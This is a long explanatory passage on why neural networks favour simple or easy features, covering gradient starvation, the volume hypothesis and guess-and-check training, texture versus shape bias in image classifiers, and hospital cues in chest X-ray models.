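The second factor, the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer, is the same for both weights. So if both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio of the features' sizes, 1 to 0.1. The model multiplies each weight by its feature's size, so the weak feature's contribution to the output, w₂s₂, is only s₂²/s₁² = 1 per cent of the strong feature's.

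As the model becomes more confident, learning slows for both weights. The shared factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when f reaches 5, which makes learning about 75 times slower. By then the strong feature has removed nearly all the error, so the weak feature's weight grows very slowly. The table compares this with the same model trained on the weak feature alone. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

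| Time | Strong feature's contribution | Weak feature's contribution, with the strong one present | Weak feature's contribution, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.53 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 6.84 | 0.07 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 9.13 | 0.09 | 4.57 |

A model with only the weak feature learns it slowly, but by time 10,000 it gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent. When the strong feature is also present, the weak one contributes about a fiftieth as much by then, and it would take until about time 10^200 to reach the 4.57 it contributes alone. If the strong feature reversed its meaning in new data at time 10,000, the output would be −9.13 + 0.09 = −9.04, and the model would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

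### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) called this effect gradient starvation and described it as frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified setting with cross-entropy loss, two classes, and two features of unequal strength that occur together in some of the examples. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is a good approximation for very wide networks.

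They also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap. The network now learned a boundary that ran through the gap and ignored the vertical coordinate, although it passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer, changing the architecture and using several standard remedies against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

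If starvation is the cause, preventing the strong feature from driving the output so high should lead a network to learn more features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. They used coloured handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75 per cent.

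Ordinary training gave 23.7 per cent accuracy on the test pictures, and the penalty raised this to 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey digits, without the misleading colours, got 73.0 per cent. The penalised network had still learned the colour code, since both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4 per cent when shown the colours without any digits. But it had also learned enough about shape for shape to outweigh colour when both were present.

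This supports the proposed mechanism, though the researchers used the test pictures to choose the training settings. The remedy also needs examples in which the features differ. In the two-weight model the features always agree, so a penalty on the output would slow both weights equally and leave the weak feature at 1 per cent of the strong one.

Starvation can also be useful when the strong feature still predicts the right answer in new data, because the network avoids learning weaker features that might only reflect chance patterns in the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the harmful case to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it has no errors left to learn from.

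### Why linear models can look unbiased

The two-weight model is linear and strongly favours the larger feature. Yet Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were nearly unbiased, while networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer were clearly biased. The two linear results probably differ because they used different data and measures of error.

In the two-weight model, both features are always right, so many pairs of weights label every example correctly, and the speed of learning determines which pair the model ends up with. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, each feature was wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, so the strong one always left mistakes that the weak one could help to correct. They also trained with squared error, which penalises the squared distance between the output and the label. For a linear model with overlapping classes, one combination of the two features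 minimises this error, whatever their sizes. If a feature is made ten times smaller, its best weight becomes ten times larger.

Gradient descent eventually finds that weight, but it takes roughly a hundred times as long for a feature a tenth of the size, so a linear model that stops training early would still look biased. The researchers measured bias against the best classifier from linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that, for two equally common classes, draws the same boundary as a linear model fitted by squared error. A linear network that trains for long enough will therefore have a bias close to zero by this measure.

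Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks are unbiased, but the proof uses another definition of bias. They consider very wide two-layer networks and examples packed closely around the average of each class. In that case, the output of a linear network is proportional to

a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the hidden numbers, a₁ and a₂ are their amplifications, and μ₁ and μ₂ increase with their reliability. The amplifications are squared, so a feature a tenth of the size again counts for 1 per cent as much as an equally reliable one. To test for bias, the researchers ask how the pattern of outputs changes when one feature becomes slightly more available. In a linear network only the overall size of the output changes, and the test corrects for size. A linear network can therefore count as unbiased in this sense while getting most of its output from the larger feature.

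Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, fail this test. If the two features are equally reliable, the network is always biased towards the more amplified one. If their reliability differs, the network is still biased towards the more amplified feature whenever that feature also has the larger product a × μ. For a shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time and a core feature that is right 90 per cent, μ is 1.04 and 1.28 respectively, so amplifying the shortcut by a factor of about 1.24 is enough to bias the network towards it. The result depends on a simplified formula for ReLU networks, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size in an ordinary network.

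### From simple to complex

The way classes are arranged along a feature, as well as the feature's size, can make it hard to learn. Shah and colleagues also analyzed a network with one hidden layer, using data with one simple feature and one three-band feature, where one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides. If the outer class falls equally often on either side, the banded feature's average is the same for both classes, and examples on the left and right push a weight in opposite directions. The simple feature always pushes its weight the same way. They proved that after a small number of training steps, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the banded one by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, and the network already classifies new examples almost perfectly.

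Other work also finds that networks learn simple things first. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that networks first learn the directions that account for most of the relation between inputs and answers, and learn linear functions before more complicated ones. The preference for slowly varying functions that Rahaman and colleagues described is another example. Whether a network then goes on to learn a harder feature depends on whether something still pushes it to, such as remaining errors or, in modular addition, weight decay. In the first experiment of Shah and colleagues, the simple feature left no errors.

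Until recently, most proofs of simplicity bias covered only data with a single input variable or linearly separable data, where a flat boundary can separate the classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends the theory to two-layer networks on more general data, assuming that the weights start very small. At first such a network outputs almost zero for every example, so all examples have equal weight in the updates to the hidden units, and the units do not yet affect one another. How fast a unit grows depends on the direction of its incoming weights, because some directions match the labels better than others.

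The growth is exponential because each unit's incoming and outgoing weights speed up each other's growth. By the time the fastest units have grown a thousandfold, a unit growing at a tenth of their rate has only doubled. A few directions therefore come to dominate the network, and how many depends on the data, not on the number of units.

Tsoy and Konstantinov studied data in four clusters, with north and south in one class and east and west in the other, so that no straight cut could separate the classes. In a network with 4,096 hidden units, almost all the units ended up pointing in one of four directions. A larger network mostly gains more copies of the same few features. The researchers' proof that this pattern lasts to the end of training assumes that a network of four units behaves in a certain way, which they checked by experiment.

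They also returned to the digit-and-photograph pairs, this time with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph. They trained an image network on matched pairs, then fitted a new classifier to its last layer of features to recover the kind of photograph. The classifier never got more than about 45 per cent right, compared with around 90 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone.

With a mild limit on the size of the new classifier's weights, this accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th pass through the training data. Without the limit, it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs had weakened but not disappeared, so a network can ignore a feature in its answers while retaining some information about it.

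### Artificial data and human learners

Most of this evidence comes from data built for the experiments. Shah and colleagues made features that were perfectly separate and, in most cases, perfectly reliable. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary photographs, where a cue is rarely right every time. The experiments show that networks can ignore a useful feature completely, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The Waterbirds results come closer to ordinary conditions, and there the preference was partial.

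People can also start with a simple rule. Rubruck and colleagues asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, with two versions of each. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person learned by trial and error over 240 trials, and the researchers trained a small network on the same sequence of trials as that person.

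Among the 63 people who saw rules and exceptions mixed together throughout, 47.6 per cent were following only the simple rule by the third of five blocks, while 25.4 per cent had also learned the exceptions. In the first block, people got 44 per cent of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if they were applying the simple rule to every bug. The networks also dropped below chance on the exceptions before recovering. In the final test, 44.4 per cent of the people and 41.3 per cent of the networks followed the rule with its exceptions.

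Some of this similarity is built in, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match the human results, and allowed for a fixed rate of random slips. Still, a second experiment with 1,027 people gave similar evidence. Those who had first practised on a task with a one-feature rule found it harder to get beyond the simple rule than those who had practised on a task that needed two features.

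People can also miss a second cue that works perfectly. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which people first learned that colour was irrelevant to a judgement, then completed hundreds of trials without noticing that colour had begun to predict the right answer every time. Their existing method still worked, so they had little reason to look for another.

A preference for simple rules therefore can't by itself explain why a network's solutions look strange to people. The bug experiment gave the networks wings, antennae and body pattern as ready-made inputs, so a one-feature rule was simple for both kinds of learner. When a network has to find its own features in raw pixels, the easiest one may be something a person would never think of using.

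## Does the preference for simple functions come from gradient descent or from the network?

The preference comes from both the network and gradient descent. Many common network designs already favour simple functions before any training, and gradient descent usually adds to this preference, most visibly when there is little training data.

The answer helps determine whether wide search produces strange solutions. Gradient starvation, in which fitting a strong feature removes the errors the network would have used to learn a weaker one, is an effect of gradient descent. If the preference for simple solutions came only from effects like this, a search over all possible weights that ignored gradients might return much stranger solutions. But if randomly drawn weights mostly give simple functions, even a very wide search over weights will mostly return simple functions, and its breadth alone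 won't make them strange.

### Drawing functions by drawing weights

A single unit with two yes-or-no inputs shows how random weights can favour some functions over others. The unit answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is above zero. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible functions, and each would have a 6.25 per cent chance if we picked one evenly at random. If we instead draw w₁, w₂ and c evenly between −1 and 1, the unit answers "always no" in 27.1 per cent of draws and "always yes" equally often. It computes "yes if the first input is on" in 4.2 per cent of draws and "yes only if both are on" in 2.1 per cent. It never computes "yes if exactly one is on", because a single unit can't. The constant answers are common because many combinations of the three numbers produce them, while only a small region of combinations produces "yes only if both are on".

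These percentages are the unit's prior over functions, written P(f) for a function f. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that in small ReLU networks the prior roughly obeys an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), up to approximation

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function, in practice its Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b are constants. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

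Complex functions are individually rare, but there are far more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. If the bound is treated as an equality, the chance of drawing any function of complexity K is

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−aK + b) = 2^((1 − a)K + b)

The table shows how this chance changes with K, compared with its value at K = 20.

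| Complexity K | Number of functions | Chance when a = 0 (functions picked evenly) | Chance when a = 0.8 | Chance when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 256 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 65,536 | 1 |

When a is 1, the fall in each function's probability as complexity rises exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions. When a is 0.8, any one function of complexity 20 is about 10^19 times as likely as any one function of complexity 100. But there are so many more functions of complexity 100 that a draw is 65,536 times as likely to give one of them as to give one of complexity 20. A network can therefore be far more likely to produce any particular simple function than any particular complex one, and still produce a complex function nearly every time.

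### Weakening the preference

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this prior explains what trained networks learn. They used functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They gave each learner the right answers for 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested its predictions on the other 64.

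About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the unseen cases. This is unavoidable, because for every fitting function that gets an unseen case right, there is another that gets it wrong and is otherwise identical.

Earlier studies had found the preference for simple functions in random networks, but researchers could not weaken it much, so they could not tell whether it caused good predictions. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function. A deep tanh network's functions become more erratic as its random weights get larger. They estimated the prior from 10^8 random draws of a ten-layer network's weights, using normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8.

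With a standard deviation of 1, the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, as the last column of the table shows. With a standard deviation of 8, each of the simplest functions was still an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that the network mostly produced those.

They then trained both networks with a variant of SGD until each fitted its 64 examples. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on the unseen cases. Over 1,000 runs, it typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the other network learned most often was typically simpler. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simplicity doesn't help.

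In another experiment, the researchers capped the complexity of the functions each learner could return, then raised the cap, in effect widening the search. The errors of the learner that picked functions evenly rose in proportion to the cap. For the network with the strong preference for simple functions, raising the cap beyond the complexity of the target made little difference. If the wide-exploration explanation is right, a larger space of candidates should lead to stranger solutions, but here the effect of a larger space depended on how strongly the learner already favoured simple functions.

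The comparison between trained networks has a weakness, because changing the spread of the random weights also changes where training starts. Mingard and colleagues therefore also predicted the results of training from the prior alone. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, its chance of fitting m training examples is about (1 − ε)^m, so

chance of ending at f ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

A rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting all 64 examples. When a is 1, being ten bits simpler than the true rule roughly makes up for this, so the two rules are about equally likely to emerge. The two-part code describes the same trade-off between a rule's length and its errors.

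The researchers applied this formula to groups of functions of similar complexity. It reproduced the main trends in the trained networks for three target functions, several sizes of training set and both strengths of preference. Since the calculation involves no gradient descent, the match is good evidence that the prior determined most of the outcome in these small networks.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger random weights also led to more complex functions and worse predictions, but those networks were too big for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues say that SGD may add useful preferences, and that the training method probably contributed much to recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

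### Pictures drawn by untrained networks

Not every network favours simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared the designs of untrained networks. They gave each network a point's horizontal and vertical position as inputs and plotted the output at each point as a shade of grey. A smooth picture means a simple function. They measured complexity by wave frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe the picture, and Lempel-Ziv compression, and the three measures agreed closely.

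With ReLU units, almost every random network produced a smooth picture, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, extra layers or larger weights made the pictures much more intricate. The number of units per layer made no difference.

Other components also affected the complexity of the functions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales signals to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do, raised complexity. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU units and residual connections became popular partly because researchers were collectively searching for designs that suit real data, in which simple patterns are common.

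They also built a network with no preference among frequencies by fixing its first layer to sine waves and giving every frequency equal weight. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but the researchers found it practically useless. So gradient descent does not lead to useful simple solutions in every architecture.

The preference also affected what networks learned from training. In one task, each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label alternates more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the rule only for 10. For 7 and 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier on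 the signals entering each unit. The multiplier had to be larger when the label alternated more often.

The same multiplier changed which cue a network used. The researchers placed a band of colour beside a handwritten digit and made the training label proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour. Networks that favoured low complexity relied on the colour. Raising the multiplier in networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations shifted them towards the digit, but raising it too far made accuracy on the digit fall again. All the networks learned by gradient descent from the same kind of data, so the difference in how much they relied on the colour came from their design.

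An untrained language model has a similar preference. Teney and colleagues gave random weights to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or word fragments). The sequences were simpler than random text. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh and sine made them more complex. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models tend to repeat themselves, but experiments on untrained networks alone can't establish that.

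### Guess and check

A more direct way to separate the network's effect from the training method's is to find weights without using gradients. In guess and check, a computer redraws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right. When the answers are continuous numbers, an exact match is practically impossible, so the computer accepts any error below a small threshold, such as 0.01 in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025). No draw depends on an earlier one, so this search over weights is about as wide as possible. Any preference among the accepted networks must come from the architecture and the way the weights are drawn.

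Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that networks found in this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by SGD. They also deliberately produced bad solutions by training networks to fit 11 examples while getting five test examples wrong, but ordinary SGD does not end up at such solutions. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, that among all the weights that fit the training data, those that also work on new data fill a much larger volume than those that don't. On this view, gradient descent finds good solutions mainly because they are more common.

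It may seem odd that blind guessing could learn anything. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise why it can. If one draw computes the right function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it considers only about 1/p candidates. The more training examples there are, the less likely it is that a bad candidate among them fits by luck. A standard formula from learning theory says that, with 95 per cent confidence,

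error on new cases ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln 20) / number of training examples

If p is one in a billion, the numerator is about 23.7, so roughly 475 examples keep the error below 5 per cent. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a result of this kind for data labelled by a narrow "teacher" network. With high probability, the solutions that fit the training data but predict badly take up a small share of the volume.

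The argument requires p to be reasonably large, and whether it is depends on the architecture. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce the findings of Chiang and colleagues when they used a network with no preference among frequencies. They argue that random solutions do well because ordinary networks usually compute simple functions, so the ones that happen to fit the data are usually simple too.

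### Sixteen images

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison between guess and check and SGD was flawed because it used larger starting weights than are standard in practice. They repeated it with a small convolutional network and 16 handwritten digits, all zeros or sevens, collecting 2,000 networks from each method. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, guess and check reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on new digits and SGD reached 83.6 per cent. With the smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

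A network with large starting weights produces large outputs, so once it gets its training examples right, its measured error is already tiny and the updates almost stop. The boundary between the classes then stays close to some of the examples. Guess and check does not have this problem, because scaling a layer's weights in a ReLU network of this kind changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class. The earlier experiment had therefore compared random networks with networks whose SGD training had stopped too early.

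Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted all 16 examples. Further training improved nearly all of them on new digits, so good solutions took up only a small part of the volume that fitted the data, and SGD moved towards them. Making the networks wider improved SGD but generally didn't improve guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

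Even so, guess and check did far better than the 50 per cent expected from a learner with no preference. On this task, the architecture accounts for about 33 percentage points of accuracy above chance, and gradient descent for about another 13. The tests had to be small because, with two classes, a random function fits 16 labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images.

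### When gradient descent is necessary

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent. They studied a simplified problem in which the learner has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments the table had 25 entries and the learner saw 15 sums, which is too few to determine 25 unrelated numbers. But the hidden table was rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of a single row, so nine numbers were enough to specify it. A learner that favours rank-one tables can therefore fill in the missing information.

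The learner represents its table as a product of several tables of weights, one for each layer. As the layers get wider, each entry of the product adds up more and more random terms. In the limit, the entries are independent, and the sums that the learner has seen give no information about the rest. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check then does no better than a single random draw made without looking at the data. The proof covers networks with several activation functions, including tanh, and networks with none. For two-layer networks without an activation function, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights does well at any width.

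Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random tables is usually close to rank one, so a deep network favours the right kind of solution before training. For networks without activation functions, the chance of guess and check failing provably shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of layers. The preference for simple functions therefore has to come from gradient descent in wide, shallow networks, but deep networks get it from their random weights.

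The theorem on width assumes a fixed limit on training error and doesn't show whether guess and check would do better under a stricter one. The theorem on depth requires rescaled weights and a rank-one table. The researchers could not test ordinary ReLU units because guess and check took too many draws. Their finding that depth helps conflicts with Peleg and Hein's results on images, so it may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

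### Up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues noticed that studies against the volume hypothesis had used very few training examples, while evidence for it came from larger sets. In particular, Yang and colleagues (2026) had estimated the volume of different solutions with methods from molecular physics, and in many of their tests typical solutions did at least as well as carefully trained networks. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested the sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

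The researchers limited every weight to +1 or −1 and estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy, because drawing random weights until a network labelled 600 images correctly was infeasible. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time. Each time the walk reaches a combination of accuracies, the algorithm makes it less likely to return there. The size of the correction needed to even out visits across the combinations indicates how many settings share each one. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

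The table gives the accuracy on new images, in per cent, for the basic network of about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all settings of the weights that fit the training images perfectly. Gradient descent used all the training images at every step, and SGD used small batches.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
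|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the lead of gradient descent over random weights fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. The researchers tested three networks on each of two datasets, and the lead of both training methods shrank between 30 and 300 images in all six cases. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead of SGD grew slightly in three of the six. At 600 images, both training methods were still ahead in every case, by 5 to 14 points.

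The gap narrows partly because all the accuracies are rising towards 100 per cent. The ratio of mistakes doesn't always fall. With 30 images from MNIST, random settings of the basic network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, and on Fashion-MNIST the ratios for both methods fell. The results suggest that the architecture matters more as data increase, but they don't show that the advantage of training eventually disappears.

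The effect of width is also unsettled. Wider networks gave better random solutions in these experiments, but width made little difference in those of Peleg and Hein, and greater width made guess and check useless in the theorem of Alexander and colleagues. The three studies used different tasks and different kinds of weights. Pakman and colleagues stress that they chose small networks with two-valued weights so that they could measure volumes, not to imitate modern training.

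### Beyond the reach of guessing

Larger networks can't realistically be trained by guess and check, because the search needs gradients or some other guidance. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that randomly drawn weights would make almost the same predictions as the trained model.

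The volume hypothesis can still apply to such models in a weaker form. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't pick each solution with exactly the probability that random sampling would give it. They find it more plausible that gradient descent leads to different low-error regions in proportion to their volume. In their experiments, networks that fitted the training data but did badly on new data sat in smaller regions than those that did well. We would expect this if the architecture gives simple functions more volume, but a region's size alone doesn't show how often training ends there.

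## Which easy cues do networks use in real images and text?

In ordinary photographs, image classifiers rely on small local details more than people do. X-ray classifiers have relied on marks that show which hospital an image came from, and networks that classify pairs of sentences have relied on the words the sentences share. Nobody added these cues deliberately, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones a network used. Different tests can give conflicting answers, and the best-known dispute is about texture.

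### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories with 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or many bottles side by side. This produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images.

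People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The researchers had used only objects and textures that all four networks recognised in the original pictures.

Of the answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the outline. The share was much lower for the networks: 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

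Texture may be the easy route because small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that could use only small patches, with no information about how distant parts of the picture fit together. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the right label was among the network's first five guesses for 70.0 per cent of pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the rate was 86.4 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Once a network uses local details, gradient starvation may keep it from learning outlines. The same architecture can rely on outlines, since a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures mostly did so.

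### Objections to the test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the design. The texture half of each image also carried colour and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. And the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

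The second objection has experimental support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that removes the texture from the background. This change moved ordinary networks' scores towards shape about as much as training on restyled pictures had on the original test. The networks had not changed, so part of the measured preference came from how much of the picture the texture filled. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect when they enlarged one of two shapes.

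Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the shapes or textures in many of the images are hard to identify. They asked 88 people to identify both in this test and in a new one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, people scored 0.73 for the shapes in the old images but only 0.29 for the textures. CNNs also had trouble. When they could choose among all the ImageNet labels, their first choice matched the shape for 4 per cent of images on average and the texture for 21 per cent. The usual scoring considers only a few categories, which raises these figures to 20 and 30 per cent.

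Shape bias is a percentage based only on the answers that match an image's shape or texture, so it doesn't show how often the network gets either one right. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from a picture at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall outline. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up the parts of the object, which they call local shape. They used a filter to smooth away fine texture while keeping most edges, and converted the picture to grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images from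 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written names.

The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Outline shuffled | Parts shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
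| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The low figure for shuffled parts seems to support them, but the table can't show whether a network depends more on local shape or on texture, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape signal, while a filter of almost the same strength as the one used in the test left about 52 per cent of the texture signal. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet.

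Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, because both saw the same altered pictures. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent. That network depended on fine texture more than people did, even if texture was not its main cue. Its accuracy also fell much more than people's when the parts were shuffled.

Kim and colleagues criticise this method as well, because it does not fully account for low-level texture. Their own test uses cleaned-up shapes from categories such as clocks and hourglasses, and cleaned-up textures from categories such as strawberries and brain coral. A network scores 1/r for an image if the right label is in place r of its ranking, so second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Texture preference is then

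texture preference = average texture score / (average texture score + average shape score)

A basic ResNet-50 scores 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. But the tests measure different things, because the new one measures how well a network recognises each cue in a pure form. A network could recognise both cues equally well and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

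### Newer image models

Models trained on captions tend to rely more on shape. On the new test, Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, another large image model. The old test gave inconsistent results for OpenCLIP. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a shift towards shape when language guides the training, based on tests with a small set of images whose shape and texture conflict. Standard image models in the same experiment still relied mostly on texture.

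CNNs with basic training depend on local details, including texture, much more than people do, but better training reduces the difference. The broader claim that CNNs prefer texture by nature has not held up. These findings still fit the easy-path explanation, because training helps determine which cues are easy to learn.

Burgert and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on other images. Removing colour did the most distinctive damage in medical images, while networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than the others did. A field of crops has no characteristic outline, so texture may be a good way to recognise it rather than a shortcut.

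### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Signs of which hospital an X-ray came from are a clearer case of a spurious cue, because they have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2 per cent of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from an Indiana network of hospitals.

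The researchers scored each network by the probability that it would rate a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Much of the first score could have come from recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the pneumonia images in the two collections but 20 per cent of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone would score 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this rule can't tell patients apart, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. These figures are close to its Indiana score, so it had also learned something about pneumonia that worked elsewhere.

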